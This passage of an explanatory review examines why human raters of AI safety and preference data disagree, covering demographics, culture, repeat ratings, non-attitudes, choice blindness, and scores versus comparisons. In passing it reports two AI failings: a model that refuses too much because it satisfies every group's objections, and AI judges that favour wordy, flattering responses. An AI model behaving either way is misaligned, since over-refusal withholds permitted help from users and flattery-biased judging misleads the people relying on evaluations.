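| DIVE | AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
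| D3CODE | Offensive text | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxic posts | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity | Types of harmful content | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| **Average** | | **5.25%** | **5.08%** |

*The added traits did not significantly improve the model's fit.

In Saakyan and colleagues' models, demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, and so did culture. Adding culture to a model that already contained demographics reduced the rater variance by a further 4.64% on average, so most of the differences between raters remained after accounting for both.

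The average for culture drops from 5.08% to 3.2% without CulturalFrames. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so it is hard to tell whether low ratings come from stricter raters or worse images. In DICES-990, "culture" means only the difference between India and the United States.

The rater effect is a single number added to all of a person's ratings, so it captures only severity. Groups therefore explain about 5% of the variation in severity, not 5% of all disagreement. In the invented example from the previous section, severity made up 15 of the 100 points of variance, so cutting it by 5.25% would remove 0.8 of a point.

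The measure can also miss large group differences. If the two groups that leaned in opposite directions in that example were equally strict on average, adding group membership to the model would not reduce the rater variance, and the 12 points of variance between them would stay in the remainder.

Saakyan and colleagues looked for such reversals in a separate analysis. They divided countries into four quadrants by their scores on the map's two scales, traditional to secular values and survival to self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably find it unsafe. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

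About 10% of items met this definition in most datasets, and 13% did in DICES-990. A stricter threshold reduced the overall rate to about 3%. A quadrant needed only three votes to qualify, so chance probably produced some of the cases. Still, a developer who looked only at average strictness would miss all of them.

### Group differences on the same item

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, calculated how much of the variation among ratings of the same item lay between groups, a measure that does include group reactions to particular items. No single trait explained more than 1.7% of this variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (Reddit comments rated by a representative American panel), or 6.2% in D3CODE (whose raters came from 21 countries). Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often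 than two from different groups, and overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

These are better estimates of the groups' share of disagreement than the fall in rater variance. But each covers only one trait, and Homan and colleagues found the clearest effects of race in combination with other traits.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) examined combinations of age, gender and ethnicity more closely in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They recruited 630 people in 30 groups, balanced by these traits, to rate about 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. Each image received about 32 ratings from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe).

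The Group Association Index measures a group's cohesion by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders. A value of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Most broad groups scored close to 1, including men (0.98), women (1.04) and Generation Z (1.04). Black raters scored about 1.1, the highest of the broad groups. Two narrower groups were more cohesive, with scores of 1.38 for Black raters from Generation Z and 1.29 for Black millennials. Comparing only age groups or only ethnic groups would have missed most of this cohesion.

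Members of a group with a high index can still agree only weakly. Reliability across all the raters averaged only 0.25. If a group's agreement with outsiders were also 0.25, an index of 1.38 would mean an internal agreement of about 0.35, which is still low. The highest values among many are also likely to be somewhat exaggerated, although both of these were statistically significant.

### What the unexplained part contains

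The usual traits explain little of the disagreement between raters. Wang and colleagues describe the rest as a mixture of idiosyncratic preferences and other unsystematic variation, but they cannot tell from their data how much there is of each.

Some of the remaining variation may come from groups that nobody recorded. The DICES surveys asked about traits such as gender, ethnicity, age and education, but two Black women of the same age may differ in religion, politics or occupation. The DICES team used demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. In D3CODE, age and gender reduced rater variance by only 0.8%, and adding cultural zones reduced it by another 4.8%. Without the zones, an analyst might have attributed all the variance left after age and gender to individual differences.

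Raters may also have understood the question differently. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful an image was to them and, separately, how harmful it might be to other people. For harm to themselves, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. For harm to others, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap was less than half as large. If raters were asked only "Is this harmful?", their answers would mix harm to themselves with harm to others.

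The variation that demographics don't explain also includes differences in how the same rater would judge a conversation at different times. If each rater judges a conversation only once, a study can't separate these differences from individual preferences. Demographics would explain equally little whether raters answered at random or held stable individual views.

Raters seem to have personal habits that persist from one item to the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used DICES-350 to simulate comparisons between a model that matched the human ratings and a worse one with 30% of its answers scrambled. Some simulated panels kept each rater's answers together across items. Others drew new raters for every item, so that any personal habits did not carry over between items.

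With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when the simulation kept each rater's ratings together and 0.019 when it ignored who gave which rating. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, so ignoring the raters made the result look more certain than it was. If raters had no lasting habits, the two methods should have given about the same p-value. The simulation doesn't show whether the habits are personal or shared by a group, or whether they are anything more than strictness.

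The habits of a few individuals can also be mistaken for a group difference. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for harmful posts about American elections and found that some political groups used the label "conspiracy" more often than others. The association was highly statistically significant but weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The roughly 3,000 labels came from only 34 workers in four political groups. The test treated each label as independent, although one worker who used the "conspiracy" label often could have shifted a whole group's figure.

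### The case for diverse panels

Supporters of diverse panels can accept that group membership explains little of the variance in ratings. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a reply unsafe. If the groups are equally large, membership explains 1% of the variance, and two members of the same group agree only one percentage point more often than two members of different groups. But a large panel from the first group will probably reject the reply, while one from the second will probably accept it. A developer who publishes majority verdicts therefore has good reason to care who is on the panel.

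In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 Americans rate the Reddit comments in the POPQUORN dataset for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters and 0.29 points higher than White raters. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly. Pei and Jurgens warn that a classifier trained on White people's ratings may underestimate how offensive a comment is to other people.

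They also found that the original labels for these comments correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of White participants, but only at about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian participants. They infer that White people probably wrote most of the original labels. This is weaker evidence, because a panel that mirrors the American population has many more White members, so the average ratings of White participants contain less noise. That would raise the correlation even if all groups had the same views.

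Practicality is another argument for panels. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that a rater's own behaviour or moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographics, but respond that this information is expensive to collect and difficult to use at scale, whereas a recruiter can easily ask someone's age or country of birth. They also warn developers not to side automatically with whichever group says "unsafe", because a model that satisfied every group's objections might refuse too much.

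### The case for modelling individuals

Those who want to model individuals object that group averages reveal little about any one person. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of research on annotator disagreement, cautions against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average. The survey also reports stable biases in individual annotators and only limited gains from adding demographics to models. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the rules that best described different groups' safety labels. Some of the rules that seemed unique to White raters turned out to be different descriptions of labels that both groups had given. The study cautions that its group findings cannot prescribe what any individual will value.

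The experiments by Wang and colleagues support this objection for individual predictions. Language models predicted whether a particular rater would find a text offensive, with or without the rater's demographic profile. Models given only instructions, without further training, had a balanced accuracy (50% is chance) of 58.7% without the profile and 58.8% when they had to reason about it. For models trained on the task, balanced accuracy fell from 58.3% without the profile to 56.5% with it.

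The profiles helped more when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text and compared the average with the share of raters who found the text offensive. In the untrained models, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging cancels out individual variation and leaves the small effects of group membership visible.

Part of this gain may be an artefact. A model given no information about the raters predicts the same yes or no for all of them, so its predicted share is always 0% or 100%. A model that varies its answers with the profile can predict a share in between, even if it uses the profile badly. The models' direct estimates of the share also improved, though by less, with the error falling from 0.065 to 0.050.

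None of this shows that modelling individual raters would work better. That depends on how much of the remaining variation comes from stable preferences, which a developer could learn from a rater's past answers. If most of it is chance, there is little to learn, and a flexible enough model would fit the noise. A developer would also have to decide what to do with the learned preferences, since the people who rate a model are rarely the people who will use it.

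On a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between recruiting more raters and learning more about each one. Homan and colleagues recommend large, diverse panels and suggest that developers who can't afford them should have each person rate fewer items, so that more people can rate each one. In DICES-350, 104 people each judged 350 conversations, for a total of 36,400 verdicts. If 1,040 people had each judged 35 conversations instead, the total would have been the same and every conversation would still have had 104 ratings. Each demographic group could have had ten times as many members, but the developer would have had only a tenth as many answers from which to learn any one person's standards.

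## Studies in which the same rater judges the same item twice

Demographics leave some of the disagreement between raters unexplained. Repeat ratings can show how much of that disagreement is stable, but researchers rarely collect them. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. More than half of these concerned machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to tell how much time passed between the two ratings, and most of the others repeated the items within a single session, when raters could easily remember their first answers.

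### Contested items, two weeks apart

In their own test, Abercrombie and colleagues asked American crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four language tasks and then label them again two weeks later. Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself | Share of disagreement expected without stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
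| Is the post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| **Overall** | **66.7%** | **74.2%** | **77%** |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. Suppose all 16 raters had the same 85% chance of calling a certain post offensive each time they read it. One rater's two answers would differ 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the time, and so would the answers of two different raters. Different raters disagree more often than that only if their chances differ, for instance because some nearly always find the post offensive and others seldom do. For yes-or-no labels,

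disagreement between raters = average disagreement with oneself + 2 × variance of the raters' chances,

provided that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. A similar relation holds for three labels. Overall, raters disagreed with each other on 33.3% of items and with themselves on 25.8%. So about three quarters of the disagreement between raters (25.8/33.3) would have arisen even if they had no stable differences. The other 7.5 points come from stable differences of every kind. In the invented example used earlier, with variances of 15 for severity, 20 for preference and 25 for occasion, the same calculation gives 25/60, or only 42%.

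If some raters remembered their first answers and repeated them, the true share is higher than three quarters. But Abercrombie and colleagues chose items because earlier raters had disagreed on them, so the figure may not hold for ordinary items. Sixteen people is also a very small sample, and those who complete every round may be more careful than those who drop out. Only the task about offensive posts resembles a safety rating. Labels also exaggerate small changes of mind, since a rater who moves from slightly below the line to slightly above it is counted as completely contradicting themselves.

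Every rater changed some of their answers the second time. The least consistent rater matched their earlier answers 67.5% of the time and the most consistent 81.5%. In an earlier study of hate speech, with a similar interval between ratings, raters matched their earlier answers 74.5% of the time on average.

The experiment also tested the reliability-stability matrix, which is meant to separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. Two researchers read each item and labelled it subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the agreement figures (p = 0.26). The test was weak because the two researchers often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. If trained linguists can't tell subjective items from ambiguous ones by reading them, there is little to validate the matrix against.

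### Safety raters after four months

The closest thing to a repeat test of chatbot safety ratings is the Google study of 990 conversations, in which 19 raters took part in both rounds, four months apart. Aroyo and colleagues counted how often each of these raters answered the same question about the same conversation differently in the second round. Eleven did so at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

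These counts are hard to interpret because Aroyo and colleagues don't report how many questions each person answered twice. The rater with 3,199 contradictions changed at least 13% of their repeated answers, because even someone who answered all 25 questions on each of the 990 conversations in both rounds would have repeated only 24,750. The true rate was probably much higher, since each conversation had 40 raters from a pool of 96, and the average person therefore judged only about 410 conversations per round. If this rater judged that many each time and the two sets overlapped only by chance, about 170 conversations, or roughly 4,300 questions, would have been repeated, and the rater would have changed about 74% of those answers.

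Two different raters in this study gave different answers to about 7% of the safety questions. The least consistent rater contradicted themselves at a rate of at least 13%, nearly twice as high, and is unlikely to be typical. Eight raters contradicted themselves fewer than ten times, either because they were very consistent or because they saw few conversations twice. The counts show that some paid safety raters change many of their answers, but they don't give an average rate.

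### The same moral choice up to twenty times

People can be more consistent when the question is moral and there are few facts to weigh. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, each patient had five listed features, such as years of life to be gained and time on the waiting list. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results come from the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

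Participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested pairs. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Abercrombie and colleagues, which measure how often two answers matched. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives two matching answers about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The average rate of matching answers across participants was higher, at roughly 80%, because some participants always made the same choice while others switched back and forth.

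Two randomly chosen participants would have disagreed about the contested pairs 40% to 50% of the time, while one participant's two answers to the same pair differed about 17% to 20% of the time. About 40% of the disagreement between people would therefore have arisen without stable differences, compared with 77% in the language tasks, so most of the disagreement about kidneys was lasting. However, each contested pair came up as many as 20 times, which gave people more chance than usual to settle on a rule or remember an earlier choice. The patients were also described by short lists of numbers, which leave less to interpret than a chatbot's reply.

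Participants who changed their choices seem to have had real priorities that didn't settle the case. Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well, because participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one contested pair. They were also less consistent when the two patients scored similarly under the weights they gave the features, as estimated from their other choices.

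In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two model responses were, then scored some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No score moved by more than one point, although different raters' scores for similarity of meaning correlated at only 0.445. This suggests that the raters had lasting personal standards. But one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so the test could have missed shifts as large as 25 points on a 100-point scale.

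### Answers without an opinion behind them

A changed answer may mean that the rater never had an opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers at one time barely predicted their answers to the same question later. He concluded that many held no view and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These preferences reflect things the person cares about, but they may change when other considerations come to mind.

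Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both are common in the ratings used to train language models. They looked for both in two datasets. The first, PRISM, contains 68,371 scored responses from conversations that 1,500 people held with chatbots (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same response from the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They read each case and assigned it to one of four types.

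| Type of response | Meaning | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference to express | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeats the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
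| Genuine preference, not yet settled | The rater cares but is ambivalent | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The table's 57% figure for non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, which were listed because the scores differed. A rater with a firm opinion could not appear among them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each type is among ratings in general. They also inferred the types largely from the content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, and classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, the kind most relevant to disputed safety ratings.

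Some of these inconsistencies may come from how the scores were collected rather than from changes over time. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants in PRISM first scored up to four models' answers together, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" with the numbers hidden. At each later turn they scored two more answers from the model they had liked best. The polite reply to "Hello" might therefore have received 100 beside a poor answer and 10 beside a much better one. Two answers from one model can also be identical, in which case the rater would have scored the same text twice on one screen. That may have happened with a reply about useful investment tips, which one person scored 100 and 50, since such a specific exchange is unlikely to recur in a separate conversation. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might mean the rater never moved the slider.

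The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of similar items in which one person scored both items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%), but only 65 of the 136 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater scored different replies to the same prompt or, in one case, replies to different prompts, so the different scores don't contradict each other. An appendix reports far more pairs at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) inconsistent. The two rates can't both describe the same set of pairs, and neither cleanly measures how often people change their minds.

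A rater whose answers are really inconsistent may still have a preference. Someone who chooses reply A over reply B three times out of four has a weak preference, but would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can reasonably train on such choices. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, which reveal nothing about the rater's values, but a developer can't tell from a single pair of answers whether the rater has a weak preference or a non-attitude.

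### Similar questions about harm

The second dataset is closer to safety rating. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harm of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (a question about today's weather) to 100 (a request about trafficking children). No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for similar prompts. They found seven such pairs, which gave 673 comparisons. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of these comparisons.

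In four of the seven pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, so the ratings should have differed. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to one asking how to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

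It's hard to think of a principle that would make one of these requests maximally harmful and the other harmless. But raters as a group did not treat them as equivalent. The first averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, perhaps because maximising power sounds more like ordinary engineering. A typical rater who read them that way would score them about 15 points apart without being inconsistent. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Two requests about finding security flaws in software had almost the same average scores (48.2 and 49.3), but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some of these raters may have changed their standard, while others may have seen a real difference between asking how a researcher would do it and asking for detailed steps.

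The upper limit of the scale can also make raters look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find a question about gaining the trust of children under 12 more harmful than a similar question about teenagers, and counted raters as consistent if the gap exceeded 15 points. Only 17% passed. But the question about teenagers averaged 79.5, and anyone who gave it 85 or more could not score the question about younger children high enough to pass. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 80% of the comparisons for this pair as marginal, although many of those raters may have thought both requests were very harmful.

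### Does removing inconsistent raters change one label in five?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking figure is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label of 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. If that is right, a developer's safety labels depend heavily on people whose answers mean little. But the calculation doesn't use repeated ratings, or even the seven similar pairs. It scores each rater on a ratio:

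inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a harm theme / variance expected for random sets of that rater's scores.

Each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, contains at least five different prompts. A rater who gives 5 to an innocent question about privacy and 95 to a request for help with stalking has a high variance within that theme, and so looks inconsistent for telling the two apart. This is a serious problem in PluriHarms, where Li and colleagues wrote prompts to cover every level from benign to clearly harmful. The ratio also varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008), as we would expect if the ratio mostly reflected how mixed the prompts in a theme are.

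Strict raters can also get a low ratio without being more reliable. A strict rater might give nearly every prompt about self-harm a score between 90 and 100 and use low scores only for plainly innocent topics. Dividing by the rater's overall variance partly corrects for scores crowding at the top, but the self-harm scores would still vary far less than a random selection of that rater's scores. A more lenient rater who spreads the same prompts from 40 to 90 would have a higher ratio, even if both raters would repeat their own scores exactly. In the data, raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters with high ratios, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as inconsistent raters being biased towards permissiveness, but it could equally be a bias in the ratio.

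The labels may have changed only because the remaining raters were more severe. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Keeping only the low-ratio half removes many of the lenient raters, so some borderline prompts become harmful. The detailed results also don't match the headline figure. Labels changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the low-ratio raters remained, and for another 11 in a separate simulation that kept only the high-ratio raters. The published figure may be the sum of the two, 28 prompts or 18.7%, but only the first simulation removes the supposedly inconsistent raters.

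The result shows that the choice of raters can change a fair number of majority labels when panels are small and prompts are borderline. To find out how many labels depend on unstable answers, researchers would need to have the same people rate the same PluriHarms prompts again, and then compare panels that differ in consistency but not in severity.

### Memory, learning and real changes of mind

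The right gap between two ratings is hard to choose. A short gap lets raters repeat their first answer from memory, which makes them look more consistent than they are, and a long gap leaves time for their views to change. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which raters became less consistent as the gap grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month. Either fading memory or changing views would produce that pattern.

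Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish real change from noise with a larger version of the kidney experiment. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Between 6% and 20% of answers to repeated scenarios differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the scenario. They also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, to see whether the person's priorities had changed.

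About half of the participants began to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have become tired and taken a shortcut, which would make the earlier answers better. Another 153 people were inconsistent on the repeated scenarios, and their estimated priorities shifted a lot. Neural networks trained on these people's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than those trained on the most stable group's. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and need to ask for reasons as well.

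The study showed raters each repeated scenario twice per session. Few people change their moral values within one sitting, so inconsistency within a session is mostly noise. Any additional inconsistency between sessions would suggest real change or a different mood, but the published stability scores pool the two kinds of inconsistency, so readers can't separate them.

Raters may also get better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written by AI. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.442 between a person's first and second labels, 0.319 between different people in the first round, and 0.327 between them in the second. Raters did not agree much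 more with their own earlier labels than with other people's.

Many of the changes looked like refinements. Raters used almost the same number of labels in both rounds, but often replaced a vague one such as "liking" with a more specific one. Language models given 30 second-round examples matched the raters' labels for the other dialogues slightly better than models given first-round examples, with a similarity of 0.536 against 0.521. Markiewicz and colleagues see this as a sign of growing competence. But the raters had labelled those other dialogues after a group session that clarified the task, while the first-round labels came before it, so the second-round examples may simply have matched the raters' newer habits. If the raters did learn, their inconsistency is partly a sign of better data, and a developer who penalised it would favour raters who had not learned.

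### Why disputed items seem to settle down

In an Estonian study, raters seemed to agree with each other more than with themselves. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. On these texts, their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, up from no more than 0.24 the first time, but with their own first scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. They recognised some of the texts but did not remember their earlier scores, so they can't have been trying to repeat or correct them.

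The main explanation is probably regression to the mean. Gailit and colleagues had picked 220 of the 250 texts because one rater's score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Suppose two raters would each give a text about 50 on average, but one day one gives it 20 and the other 80. Researchers looking for large disagreements will select that text. On a second reading, both raters will probably score it closer to 50, so their agreement will improve even though neither has changed their mind. The selected first scores contain unusually large occasion variation, which also lowers each rater's correlation with themselves. The result therefore doesn't contradict the four-part model, in which people should agree with themselves at least as well as with others.

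A fourth rater later scored all 1,000 texts, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the rise in agreement is due to regression to the mean. Her scores had played no part in selecting the disputed texts, and on those texts they correlated at 0.42 and 0.40 with the other two raters' second scores. Across the full dataset, she agreed with the original raters at least as well as they agreed with each other. If the second scores were just fresh readings, the two raters should therefore have agreed with each other about as well as with her. They agreed much better, so something besides regression to the mean may have drawn their scores together. Both had worked through a batch made up mostly of disputed texts, and one said that a run of subjective texts made her look harder for signs of objectivity in the next.

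Developers who recheck only their most disputed safety ratings should expect the same apparent improvement and not credit it to better instructions or more careful raters. Abercrombie and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing items on which earlier raters had disagreed and then measuring both kinds of agreement in new people. Choosing the repeats at random also avoids it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents per rating, so 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

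If raters match their own answers 75% of the time, 500 repeats give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is enough to measure the stability of the whole pool. For a single rater with 20 repeats, the margin is about 19 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably. A developer who dropped raters based on so few repeats would lose many who looked inconsistent only by chance.

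## Experiments that change how raters are asked

In a repeat test, researchers ask raters the same question again and attribute any change in the answers to the raters. In other experiments, they change the question, how the responses appear on screen, or what raters know beforehand. If the answers change too, some of what looks like a rater's personal preference depends on how the developer asked.

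### Showing raters a choice they did not make

Wu's 50 participants each saw 20 prompts from Anthropic's published dataset and picked the better of two responses shown side by side. After half of these choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page actually showed the response they had rejected. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice such a swap. They first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces.

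Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. In one trial, the two responses explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page swapped in the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the line about brightness, which was not in the response they had chosen.

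Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, but clear cases were a minority. Language models sorted the justifications by which response they described, and Wu checked the results by hand.

| What the justification described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The rejected response shown on the page | 21.0% |
| The response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
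| The swap itself | 9.0% |

The second row is evidence that the first choices were not arbitrary. One participant praised a response for its detail about what Columbus wanted to do, but only the response they had originally chosen contained that detail. These raters had a reason for their choice and still remembered it. They may not have checked which text was on the next page.

Researchers have to ask raters the same question twice to find out whether a choice was arbitrary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same response the second time in 68% of 75 comparisons. Wu leaves such a test for future work.

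The swap also comes after the participant has chosen. In ordinary rating work, the developer stores the original choice, which would have been correct in all 200 trials. Choice blindness would affect the data only if the developer also trained on the written reasons or asked raters to confirm their choices later. Wu's separate experiments with deliberately swapped training labels show how wrong labels affect a reward model, but the 91% figure doesn't measure how many wrong labels raters produce.

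### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and then explained their choices aloud. In eight trials, the screen showed the photograph they had rejected. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the swaps and asked which pairs were affected, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to.

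In a second experiment, using black-and-white photographs of faces, 23 other people identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Across both experiments, the figure was 65.5%. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after swaps they did not mention.

Of the ten people in the first experiment who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. A cooperative participant can therefore plausibly justify a response they know is wrong. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have worked out some of the swaps afterwards instead of remembering them. The large difference between photographs and faces also makes it hard to say what share of Wu's participants noticed swaps between texts.

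The two studies also counted detections differently. Grassi and colleagues counted a justification that clearly referred to the original choice as a report of the swap, while Wu required an explicit statement that the response was the wrong one. Wu's participants detected 9% of swaps under this strict rule and would have detected up to 43.5% under the looser one. Wu argues that silent detection makes no practical difference, because a rater who notices the swap but doesn't object produces the same data as one who doesn't notice. That may be true of the data, but silent detection matters a great deal for the claim that people don't know their own preferences.

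People also seem more likely to notice changes to their answers when they hold firm opinions. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), thousands of Argentinians stated their views on political issues online before a presidential election. The survey then showed them some of their answers, moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted 55% of the altered answers, but were less confident in these than in their unaltered answers. They noticed the changes more often when their original opinion was strong. Raters might likewise notice a swapped answer about safer-injection advice if they have firm views on it, but miss one about Lucifer if they have no particular interest in the subject.

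### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared them directly. The researchers then checked whether the response with the higher score also won the comparison.

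The two methods gave different verdicts for 59% of the pairs. Most of these conflicts were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs. Ties are common with scores partly because people mostly use the top of the scale, and about 80% of the responses scored above 4.

Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so this doesn't show that individual raters contradicted themselves. Some of the conflict would have arisen even if both groups had answered the same question. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth worker's comparisons matched the combined verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the scores and comparisons was 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2), so changing the question caused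 no more visible disagreement than bringing in another person. The question may still have had an effect, because the 63.1% compares two combined verdicts, which should contain less noise than one worker's answers.

The choice of question made a clearer difference when Bansal and colleagues evaluated improved versions of Alpaca. They trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on comparisons from GPT-3.5, then used each to select the best of 64 candidate responses. People judged the selected responses against those of a reference model. When people made comparisons, selecting with the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting with the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively, so the two versions appeared nearly equal.

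Comparisons may produce more agreement than scores, particularly when the criteria are vague. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both compared and scored paintings. On all five criteria, they agreed more when comparing than when scoring, and the difference was largest for overall quality. This fits the four-part model, in which a comparison removes differences in severity.

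However, higher agreement does not guarantee better judgements. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) asked AI judges to assess only whether responses followed instructions. The judges favoured assertive, wordy and flattering responses more when comparing two responses than when scoring each one separately. If human raters share this weakness, they could agree more in comparisons because the same irrelevant features sway them all.

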